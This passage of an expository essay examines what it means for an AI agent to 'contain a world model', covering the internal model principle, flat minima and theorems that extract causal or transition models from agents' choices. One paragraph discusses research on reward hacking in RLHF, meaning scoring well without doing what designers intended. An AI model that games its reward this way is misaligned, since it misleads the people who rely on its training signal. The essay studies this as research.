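| What stays fixed | The exosystem's dynamics, the controller and the linearity of the plant | The disturbance is constant and the integrator doesn't leak |
| Performance standard | The error goes to exactly zero and the loop stays stable | $x$ goes to 0 |
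| Information the agent gets about the variation | Only the error | The temperature, but not $a$, $b$ or $d$ |
| What "model" means | Copying, once for each regulated variable | One store that obeys $\dot z = 0$ at zero error |

The word "robust" means little until someone has filled in the first three rows. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi define robustness only relative to a desired property and a rule for which systems count as close to the original. Any working controller is robust if no other system counts as close, but it has to work in every system under consideration if they all do. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* requires a system to steer the world "robustly", a word that Wentworth added after a reader noticed it was missing, but it doesn't specify which changes the system has to survive.

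*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* suggests loosening the performance standard by counting small errors as zero, so that the proof would cover controllers that never quite become perfect. This might not always work, because the ignored errors might grow in a chaotic system, as the post notes.

The fourth row matters because of an argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Wentworth repeats in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). Training can fix some of a system's choices in advance, but those choices have to suit every environment the system might face. The system can make other choices while it runs, using what it has observed. If the best choice varies a lot between environments and observations help predict it, the system does better by choosing while it runs, which favours a system that does its own search. The linear controller is at the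 other extreme, because it does not identify which plant it is controlling.

### Candidates and criteria

At least five things could vary in place of the plant's parameters:

- the environment's mechanisms, when an intervention changes how one variable affects another
- its physical parameters, such as the friction in a simulator that trains a robot
- the goal
- the input sequence, for example when a detour takes a driver off the usual route
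- the network's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A good candidate has to meet three criteria. Training must select for systems that survive the variation, or the theorem won't apply to trained systems. The variation must break coincidental success, as a slightly stronger heater did for the controller that measured the disturbance. The candidate must also rule out success by brute force. Commenters on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* discussed a nuclear bomb, which very reliably changes its surroundings but has no model of them. One suggested requiring a system's actions to depend on its starting situation, which would exclude a bomb because it does the same thing everywhere. High gain is a milder case of brute force, since it withstands changes to the heater without a model.

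Finally, the variation must leave fixed whatever the theorem says the agent models. Changing the goal meets this condition because the environment stays the same. But if the friction changes in every episode, the theorem can't show that the network contains the right value for friction. At most, the network could model the range of values or have a way of estimating the current one.

### Changing the weights

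Some training methods disturb the network itself. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step, and other methods add random noise to the weights. The network then has to perform well despite these disturbances.

Ordinary training may have a similar effect. It adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures the network's mistakes. A *flat minimum* is a setting of the weights at which the loss is low and stays low nearby. If $\theta$ is such a setting and $\varepsilon$ a small change to it, then

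$$L(\theta + \varepsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac12\, \varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$ on average, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The worst change of length $\rho$ raises it by $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. Training with weight noise therefore penalizes average damage, while *sharpness-aware* training tries to limit the worst case.

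According to *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), standard training favours flat minima even without these methods. Training estimates each step from a small batch of data, and the noise in those estimates drives the weights out of sharp minima.

An optimum is *broad* if small changes to the system's own parameters barely reduce its performance, and *robust* if the same is true of small changes to its environment. Wentworth argues more generally that natural selection and gradient descent should both find broad optima, because neither can reach an excellent design whose neighbours all perform badly. This shows only that an optimum needs a path leading to it, and a narrow peak can have one. The noise in training is a better reason to expect a broad optimum.

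Weight perturbation therefore meets the first criterion, perhaps better than any other candidate, since training selects for robustness to it without anyone planning this. It also leaves the outside world fixed. But it handles coincidental success poorly, as the controllers for the heated room show. In this example, $a = b = 1$, the disturbance $d$ is constant, and errors are given as fractions of $d$.

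| Controller | Original error | Change to the controller | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures $d$ and applies $u = -d$ | 0 | Output 10% stronger | 10% |
| Integrator with $k = 1$ | 0 | $k$ 10% higher | 0 |
| Integrator with $k = 1$ | 0 | Leak of 0.1 | 9% |
| Proportional with $k = 99$ | 1% | $k$ 10% lower | 1.1% |

Making a controller's output 10% stronger has the same effect on the room as making the heater 10% stronger. Changing an output weight can therefore stand in for changing the plant, and it exposes the controller that relied on a coincidence. But noise on all the weights would also make the integrator leak, which damages its internal model. The proportional controller has no internal model, and the noise barely affects it. If training penalized only sensitivity to weights, it could favor that controller over the integrator, though high gain would still perform worse under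 delay and sensor noise.

The link between weights and plant also appears in reinforcement learning. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that if a policy's reward stays high under small changes to its weights, it also stays high under small changes to its actions. This is because changing the weights changes the actions, so a policy that tolerates changes to its weights must also tolerate the resulting changes to its actions. In simulations, policies with flatter rewards also performed better when the environment's transition probabilities and reward functions changed. Training for robustness to weight changes could therefore also produce some robustness to changes in the environment.

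### Does weight robustness favour any structure?

Wentworth expects broad optima to be modular, meaning that the system consists of parts with few connections between them. If a part has many parameters but affects the others through only a few quantities, many changes to its parameters will leave those quantities, and so the rest of the system, alone. That argument seems plausible. Wentworth also gives a mathematical one, which measures the width of an optimum by the determinant of $H$. For two parameters,

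$$\det H = H_{11}H_{22} - H_{12}^2,$$

where $H_{12}$ measures how strongly the two interact. Wentworth concludes that the optimum is broadest when $H_{12}$ is small, but this seems to be backwards. The area in which the loss stays below a given level is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, so interaction makes it larger. With $H_{11} = H_{22} = 1$, raising $H_{12}$ from 0 to 0.9 makes the area 2.3 times as large. The same change leaves the average damage from noise as it was and nearly doubles the worst-case damage. Whether broad optima favour modularity therefore depends on the measure of breadth, and only the worst-case measure supports Wentworth's conclusion here.

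A commenter suggested that modularity in biology may have arisen because selection favoured the ability to change, rather than insensitivity to mutation. The genes that lay out an animal's body let a small mutation make a large change, such as adding a whole segment, without doing the animal much harm.

Recent experiments link robustness to weight perturbations with several features of networks, none of which is a world model. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) perturbed the weights of modular networks and found that those with larger modules were more robust, as expected from their greater redundancy. In networks with small modules, weights generated by a second network were more robust than weights trained directly.

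Peng and colleagues connect flatness with sparse *activations*, in which only a few units respond to any given input. They prove that the degree of activity in certain layers equals a measure of sharpness divided by a product of input sizes and gradients. But they find that activity falls during training because the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so flatness only partly explains the sparsity. By contrast, *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) studies networks with sparse *connections* and reports that they lost accuracy very quickly when the experimenters shuffled their weights or added noise. Robustness differed slightly between two training methods, which the paper attributes to the sizes of the weights.

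Weight robustness can differ even between two versions of the same structure. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its loss is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, but the trace of $H$ is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second. Weight noise would strongly favour the first, though neither contains more of a model than the other.

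There is better evidence that weight robustness affects behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards flat regions reduces reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers of the reward wanted. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, reports the best results from flattening the reward with respect to both inputs and parameters. It's not clear how general this is. In a discussion of *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, which covers fine-tuning models by trying random changes to their weights, a commenter doubted that reward hacking is usually more fragile than other strategies. The reward function doesn't distinguish hacking from honest success, so there is no obvious reason why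 the optimum should have a different shape for one than for the other.

### Sampled and guaranteed robustness

Structural stability covers every plant in some neighbourhood of the original, whereas training covers only the cases that happen to come up. Control theorists have worked out how much difference this makes for linear systems. Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, consider controllers that have to work only for a chosen set of plants, such as a machine before and after one particular component fails. Suppose the targets oscillate at frequency $\omega$ with amplitudes $a$, and let $P(i\omega)$ be the matrix that turns a plant's inputs at that frequency into its outputs. If the matrices are invertible, the smallest number of copies of the exosystem that a controller can manage with is

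$$\sigma = \dim \operatorname{span}\{P(i\omega)^{-1}a\},$$

where $P$ ranges over the chosen plants. Each plant needs one particular input to hit its targets, and $\sigma$ counts how many of those inputs are independent.

If ten rooms must each reach a constant temperature, for which $\omega = 0$, Francis and Wonham's theorem requires ten integrators. Three are enough if the controller only has to work for three versions of the ten rooms. If it also has to work in a small neighbourhood of each version, however small, it needs ten again, a result Laakkonen and Paunonen attribute to Locatelli and Schiavoni. Even an infinite set of plants may need less than the full model if the plants vary in few enough directions. Laakkonen and Paunonen's laboratory example has five water tanks with valves in unknown positions, and a reduced model works for every position.

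The formula also implies that, in this setting, a finite sample can force a structure that gives a general guarantee. If the inputs required by ten versions of the rooms are all independent, the controller must have ten integrators. A controller with all ten works for every small change to the rooms, including changes nobody sampled.

A trained network can avoid this in ways that a linear controller can't. It might detect which of the ten versions it faces and use a separate rule for each. It also needs only a low average loss, which it can achieve while failing badly in rare cases. Testing can miss these failures too. A network that fails in 0.3% of environments has about a one in twenty chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Wentworth expects the noise from finite samples to push training towards robust optima. That is reasonable, but a tendency towards robustness is much weaker than success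 in every case.

Training can sometimes guarantee good performance across a whole set of reward functions. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning rewards an agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing its task. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that an agent trained this way on one reward function also does well on every function in a set of similar ones, even if an adversary picks the function after seeing which states the agent visits. But the agent gets this robustness by randomizing its actions, so the result gives no reason to expect the agent to contain a model of how the rewards vary.

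### When nobody specifies the disturbances

Even if a network succeeded in every case of some class, applying the internal model principle would require knowing the class. A control engineer knows the equation that generates the disturbances, and the theorem's conclusion is about that equation.

Nobody writes down such an equation for a chatbot or a household robot. Its developers have the training data, but they don't know what users will ask of it next year or which features of its surroundings will stay the same. Even the distinction between what varies and what stays fixed may be unclear. As Bin, Astolfi and Marconi point out, the exosystem and the plant jointly determine which signals a nonlinear regulator has to produce, so in general it doesn't make sense to treat changes to one separately from changes to the other.

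If researchers defined the class afterwards, as all the disturbances the network turns out to handle, a network that could handle only constant disturbances would count as having a complete model of its class, and they could not use the theorem to predict its failure at the first oscillation. Nayebi instead specifies a family of tests in advance and draws conclusions only about the distinctions those tests require. Researchers can use this theorem because they can choose the tests and measure the network's regret on them. They would still need separate evidence that the tests resemble what the network will face after its release.

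## Agents that adapt to changed environments

One can specify such tests in advance by writing down a causal model of the environment and listing the ways someone could interfere with it. Using this approach, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent performs well under every kind of interference on a long list, an outsider can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. They present this as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem, but it has more in common with the internal model principle, because its premise is that the agent succeeds despite changes to the environment.

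### Shifts as interventions

A *causal Bayesian network* consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. If $pa_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable $i$, the probability of a complete set of values is

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid pa_i).$$

An *intervention* replaces some of the tables and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a disease causes a rash. Curing the disease makes the rash less likely, but treating the rash with a cream does nothing to the disease. You can't learn this from medical records alone, because a network in which the rash caused the disease could fit the same records exactly. A doctor who has to deal with both kinds of change needs to know more than how often the disease and the rash occur together.

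A *distributional shift* is a change in the process that generates an agent's data. Richens and Everitt represent each shift as an intervention. They use *local* interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value without regard to the other variables. The function might set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or swap 0 and 1. Other interventions can presuppose the direction of the arrows, which would make a proof about recovering the arrows circular. An experimenter can also choose between local interventions at random, with any probabilities, which gives a *mixture*. Even before mixing, a network of ten yes-or-no variables allows about a million combinations of local interventions.

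The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables, and then receives a utility between 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt describe the agent purely as a map that takes an exact description of the shift $\sigma$ and returns a policy $\pi_\sigma$. The theorems don't depend on how the agent finds that policy. Its regret, which here means the shortfall in expected utility, must be at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions, even when the experimenter hides some of the agent's observations.

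Richens and Everitt make two further assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that goes on to affect the utility.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best in every environment.

The first assumption allows tasks such as diagnosis and prediction but excludes most control problems. It excludes the heated room because the heater changes the temperature, which determines the utility. A single heating decision would fit if the utility function specified how the heater affects the temperature. But the outsider has to know the utility function in advance, so the extracted model would cover the weather but not the heater, as in the linear theorem.

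### The three theorems

- **Theorem 1.** In almost all environments that satisfy the assumptions, an agent's policies determine the causal model exactly if the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. The model covers all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly.
- **Theorem 2.** If the regret is at most $\delta$, the policies determine an approximate model. Each probability in it is wrong by at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The model may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
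- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy under every shift, for any utility function of the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

The model in Theorem 1 includes variables that the agent never observes. Theorems 1 and 3 together imply that an agent's decisions for one utility function determine the best decisions for every other. An outsider could therefore compute those decisions, though the agent itself might not be able to make them.

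"Almost all" excludes environments whose probabilities and utilities happen to satisfy certain exact equalities. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. If only the average matters to the expected utility, the variable can't be inferred from the agent's decisions. The exceptions have *measure zero*, which means that the chance of getting one by drawing the probability tables and utilities at random from a smooth distribution is zero. But environments that people design, such as games, can contain exact ties. And when $\delta$ is above zero, an environment that is only close to an exception can contain relationships too weak to detect.

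### Extracting a probability by hand

The proof repeats one simple trick. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing a hidden variable $X$, which is either 0 or 1, and scores nothing for a wrong guess. Let $p$ be the probability that $X = 1$. The experimenter, who doesn't know $p$, announces that with probability $q$ some device will force $X$ to 0. Then $X = 1$ with probability $(1-q)p$, and a perfect agent guesses 1 as long as this is more than a half. As $q$ rises, the agent's guess flips where

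$$(1-q)\,p = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{2(1-q)}.$$

A flip at $q = 0.375$ therefore means that $p = 0.8$. If the agent already guesses 0 at $q = 0$, then $p$ is below a half, and the experimenter can find $p$ by forcing $X$ to 1 instead.

The experimenter never has to observe $X$ but must know the scoring rule. If a correct guess of 1 scored twice as much as a correct guess of 0, the same flip would mean $p$ was about 0.53. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

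The same method also finds the arrows in a causal graph. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an agent guesses the value of a variable $A$ that may or may not depend on another variable $B$. The flip shows that $A = 0$ with probability 0.7 when $B$ is held at 0, and with probability 0.1 when $B$ is held at 1. Changing $B$ changes the distribution of $A$, so $B$ is a cause of $A$. In a larger network, the experimenter starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes, holding the remaining variables fixed so that an indirect cause doesn't look like a direct one.

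Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. The two guesses differ in expected score by $|2(1-q)p - 1|$, so the agent can choose either guess whenever $(1-q)p$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If $p = 0.8$, the agent's choice can flip anywhere between $q = 0.3125$ and $q = 0.4375$, and the experimenter's estimate of $p$ can be anywhere between about 0.73 and 0.89. The experimenter could still draw the arrow from $B$ to $A$ despite this much error, because 0.7 and 0.1 are far apart. If the two estimates were 0.7 and 0.65, their ranges would overlap and the experimenter would have to leave the arrow out.

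Theorem 3 goes in the other direction, from an agent's beliefs to its regret. For example, an agent that believed $p$ was 0.75 would flip slightly too early, at $q = 0.333$, but its regret would never exceed 0.067.

Richens and Everitt tested the extraction algorithm on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. When they allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the algorithm found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they simulated the agents by calculating the best decision from the true model and then adding mistakes within the allowed regret. The experiment therefore tests the algorithm and gives no evidence about whether trained agents adapt this well.

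*Proof Explained for "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post that reconstructs the proof step by step, argues that Theorem 2 relies on three conditions that the paper doesn't state:

- The agent never chooses at random.
- Its regret is small for every possible observation, and not just on average.
- Its flips are slightly shifted versions of a perfect agent's flips.

The first condition matters even in the guessing example. At $q = 0$, an agent that guesses 0 one time in six has a regret of exactly 0.1, so an agent could randomize at every $q$ and never switch cleanly from one guess to the other. The third condition doesn't matter in this example, because the algorithm only needs the share of values of $q$ at which the agent guesses 1, and that share stays between 0.3125 and 0.4375 however often a deterministic agent flips back and forth. Levine lists the related open problem of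 how many experiments the extraction needs if each one returns only a single sampled action.

### When decisions affect the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. "Mediation" means that a decision affects the utility through the environment. Dropping the assumption extends the setting to tasks such as controlling a robot, driving a vehicle or heating a room.

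Their earlier workshop paper, the source of the example with $A$ and $B$, shows what the extension can require. Its algorithm works only if the agent is perfectly optimal and the outsider already knows the decision's direct effects, including their probabilities. In one example, an AI controlling a sprinkler has to keep the grass wet without wasting water. The outsider has to supply the probability that the grass is wet, given whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. The algorithm then recovers how likely rain is in each month. As in the linear theorem, it does not recover the effects of the agent's actions.

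Ceriscioli and Mohan recover more when the agent acts repeatedly. The outsider then needs to know only a decision's effects within the same time step. The algorithm treats the previous decision as an ordinary variable and infers how it changed the present state. If the environment's rules stay the same over time, this gives the probability of each next state after each action, which is a world model in the full sense. But the algorithm relies on the agent choosing the decision that maximizes reward in the same step, and an agent that plans ahead might give up some of that reward for a larger one later.

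The workshop paper leaves the case of agents with some regret to future work. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ceriscioli says in an AIhub interview, *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and that no scalable version exists yet.

### Telling the agent what has changed

The table compares Richens and Everitt's result with the linear internal model principle on the five things that any such theorem has to specify.

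| | Linear theorem | Richens and Everitt |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The plant's parameters, by any small amount | Any environment variable that affects the utility, by any amount |
| What stays fixed | The exosystem's dynamics | The original causal mechanisms and the utility function |
| Performance standard | The error goes to exactly zero | Regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift |
| Information the agent gets about the variation | Only the error | An exact description of the shift |
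| What "model" means | Copying | Extractability |

The first row is the most obvious difference, because the experimenter interferes with the same variables that the agent turns out to model. This is consistent with the rule that a regulator models only what stays fixed, since in the guessing example $q$ varies while $p$ remains 0.8. Each shift overrides a mechanism some of the time, and the outsider recovers the original mechanism. If $p$ also changed from test to test, there would be no single number to recover.

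The interference makes the model much more complete. By overriding different variables, the experimenter can make the best decision depend on each mechanism in turn, which tests every mechanism that matters to the utility. The changes can also be large. Levine gives the example of connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that the thermostat makes a cold room colder. The integrator would fail in the same way, since it works only if the heater's strength $b$ is positive.

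The result depends at least as much on the description of the shift, which specifies $q$ but contains nothing about $p$. If the agent flips at the right point without any other new information, it must already have had $p$, or something equivalent. Error feedback plays a similar role in the internal model principle, because it gives the controller no input when the error is zero.

Few agents receive a description of how their environment has changed. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* compares such a description to a sense organ outside the world in which the agent acts. The idea is more realistic for a language model, since a user can describe the change in a prompt, but a robot on an unfamiliar floor has to work out the friction for itself.

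Richens and Everitt argue that their theorem also covers agents that receive no description, because an agent that does well without one would do just as well if it received one and ignored it. One of them repeats this argument in a comment on the *Illustrated Summary*.

The argument is valid, but under the paper's assumptions no agent that relies only on its ordinary observations can have very low regret under every shift. Some shifts hide all of the agent's observations or fix them at constant values. The agent then has to make the same decision whatever has happened to the hidden variables, and the second assumption implies that no single decision is always best. In the guessing example, such an agent could do no better than toss a fair coin, and its regret would be 0.5 whichever value the experimenter forced $X$ to take.

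An agent that has to detect the shift therefore needs another source of information, most obviously experience after the shift. Richens and Everitt's mathematics allows this, but it changes what the result implies about the agent. Suppose a learner that knows nothing about $X$ makes a thousand practice guesses after each shift, checks its scores and settles on the better guess. It will flip close to $q = 0.375$, and an outsider will correctly calculate that $p$ is about 0.8. But the learner didn't have this information before it practiced.

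The integrator in the heated room is a similar case. Its output settles at $-d/b$, so an observer who knew the disturbance $d$ could calculate the heater's strength $b$ from it, even though the controller started with no estimate of $b$.

Richens and Everitt's own discussion of transfer learning, in which a system trained in some environments must work in others, fits this reading. There they conclude only that the original training data and the data from all the shifted environments *together* determine the causal model. The stronger claim, that the agent itself has learned the model, is convincing for agents that adapt without further training.

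Most agents of interest probably fall in between. The less new data an agent needs after a shift, the more it must have known beforehand, so a theorem about agents that detect shifts would probably have to limit how much new data they get. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes one way such an agent could work. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of hidden state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities as it acts. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that even when the shift is unknown, the problem keeps the mathematical structure that a standard family of planning algorithms relies on. But their agent starts with a causal model, and they don't show that every successful agent needs one.

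An agent also can't always identify the shift. If a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. The results look the same. An agent that only has to bet on the coin doesn't need to know which has happened, so its success wouldn't show that it knew.

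### Extractable, but not necessarily used

Even an agent that knows the shift and has zero regret needn't contain anything that looks like a causal network. In the guessing example, it could follow the rule "guess 1 if $q$ is below 0.375". Anyone who knows the scoring rule can work out from that threshold that $p = 0.8$, but the agent never estimates $p$ or predicts $X$. Richens and Everitt's theorems establish only extractability, one of the four meanings of "contains a model".

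The *Illustrated Summary* objects to the term "world model" for this reason, and also because the extracted model depends on which variables the outsider chooses. An outsider could question the same person or language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about dietary habits and life expectancy, and would extract a different causal network each time. The post suggests that each network shows what the agent's behaviour implies about the chosen variables, whatever concepts the agent uses.

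Altair suggests capping the length of the policy's description to rule out lookup tables, and such a cap could strengthen the conclusion. A network of ten yes-or-no variables with at most two direct causes each needs no more than 40 probabilities. A table of decisions would need an entry for each of the million or so combinations of local interventions, and still more for the mixtures. Richens and Everitt's theorems include no such cap, so they apply equally to an agent that uses the table.

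## Agents that pursue many goals

An agent also faces variety if its environment stays the same but people keep giving it new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt prove that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out from its choices how the environment responds to its actions. The linear internal model principle doesn't guarantee a model of those responses; in a heating system, for example, it guarantees that the controller models the weather but not the heater.

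### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with finitely many states and actions. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as breaking a vase. A world model here is an estimate of every $P_{ss'}(a)$, so it has to predict the results of actions, not just describe the present state.

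The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several of these sub-goals in order, and it can offer a choice between sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that each have to succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

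The *failure rate* $\delta$ is a limit on the agent's normalized regret. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance. The agent's choices must be deterministic, but the theorem assumes nothing about the agent's inner workings or training.

### How one action reveals a probability

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens 70% of the time when pushed, then falls shut again. An outsider who doesn't know this percentage gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left now and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open more than $k$ times.

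After the first turn, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing. It can't affect how often the door opens, so its first action amounts to a prediction about the number of openings.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | A perfect robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

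The outsider raises $k$ one step at a time and notes when the robot first turns left. This happens at $k = 7$, the median number of openings, and the algorithm estimates the probability as $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$. A perfect robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow that range.

A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of up to 0.5, it could turn left as early as $k = 6$, because a 35% chance of success is more than half of the best possible 65%. It could also wait until $k = 8$. The estimate could therefore be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

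The outsider never has to see the door, and can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for making the push and one for its result, and the first turn adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

Theorem 1 bounds the error of the extracted model $\hat P$ for any depth $n > 1$ and any failure rate below 1:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

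For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need a depth of 451 for the same guarantee. So even an agent that usually fails must have a lot of information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. But the guarantee improves slowly with depth. With a failure rate of 0.1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes a depth of more than 5,500. When the failure rate is very small, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

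The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 and failure rate 0.1 is about 0.007, several times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

### Agents with only immediate goals

At depth 1 the formula gives no bound, and Theorem 2 shows that a better proof wouldn't give one either. The theorem concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals are all about the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability.

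A myopic agent only has to know which action is best for each goal. If a robot has two ways of pushing a door and always chooses the first, an outsider learns only that the first works at least as often as the second. Both could work 90% of the time, or 1%. In an environment where every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any probability.

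### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where an action could have at most five different results in any state. Each agent moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, then built a model from this experience and used it to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agent's choices. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of experience.

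| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every depth, every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem uses the worst-case failure rate, which was therefore 1 for every agent, so it guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low. This matters because real agents will nearly always have some goals they can't achieve.

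Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper goals hardly helped, but more experience still helped. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 trials is typically off by about 3 percentage points.

The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent that has one. It provides no evidence about agents trained without an explicit model, the agents a selection theorem is supposed to cover.

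### Random choices and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and that it always knows its state.

Random choices can hide what an agent knows. If the robot tossed a fair coin to decide which way to turn, it would succeed half the time for every $k$, which is enough for a failure rate of 0.5 but reveals nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5 and looks for the point where the robot becomes more likely to turn left than right. The guarantee is also weaker. For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error rises from about 0.105 to 0.19.

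The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually find the door and push it as often as necessary, without ever knowing where it is. It only has to get the first turn right. Cifuentes notes that adding a time penalty might make the theorem false. Defining goals in terms of what the agent observes would also change the result, because an agent to which everything looked the same could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

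Another of the paper's theorems uses simpler goals. Listing every possible order of openings and failures in 25 pushes takes about 33.5 million sequences, but a choice between just two, such as several openings in a row or several failures in a row, can be enough. With the sticky door, a perfect robot would rather bet on three openings in a row (34%) than on a single failure (30%), but would rather bet on the failure than on four openings in a row (24%). These two choices alone show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time. The simplified algorithm in the 2025 experiment used the same type of goal.

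### Low regret on average

Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over a specified set of tests, and also allows random choices. The argument starts from a single bet on whether an event will happen. Let $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let $w$ be the agent's probability of making the worse bet. The normalized regret is then

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

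If the event is 80% likely, then $m = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.75w$. An agent with a regret of 0.075 on this bet therefore makes the worse choice 10% of the time. When the odds are nearly even, the coefficient of $w$ is close to zero, so low regret again reveals little.

Nayebi applies this to the same either-or goals. The method adds up the robot's probabilities of turning right at each value of $k$ instead of looking for a single switch. For a perfect robot at the sticky door, it gives the same estimate of 0.65. The average error of the extracted model is small if the average regret is low and the number of attempts is large.

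But an average over all possible transitions can be misleading. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states but each action has at most five possible results. At least 99.5% of the tests then concern transitions that never happen. An agent that treated every transition as impossible would have an average regret of at most 0.5%, and a model that gave every transition a probability of zero would have an average error of 0.001. So low average regret is weak evidence of an accurate model unless the tests include enough cases with different answers. Nayebi adds such a condition for environments with hidden states.

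In those environments, the agent bets on future observations instead of hidden states. Each test specifies a series of actions, and the agent bets on whether the resulting observations will have some property. The agent only reports its bet, and the actions then follow automatically. An agent with low average regret must bet correctly on most tests that aren't close to even. But its bets show only whether each probability is above or below 50%. Nayebi constructs two environments that differ in some of these probabilities but have the same best bet in every test.

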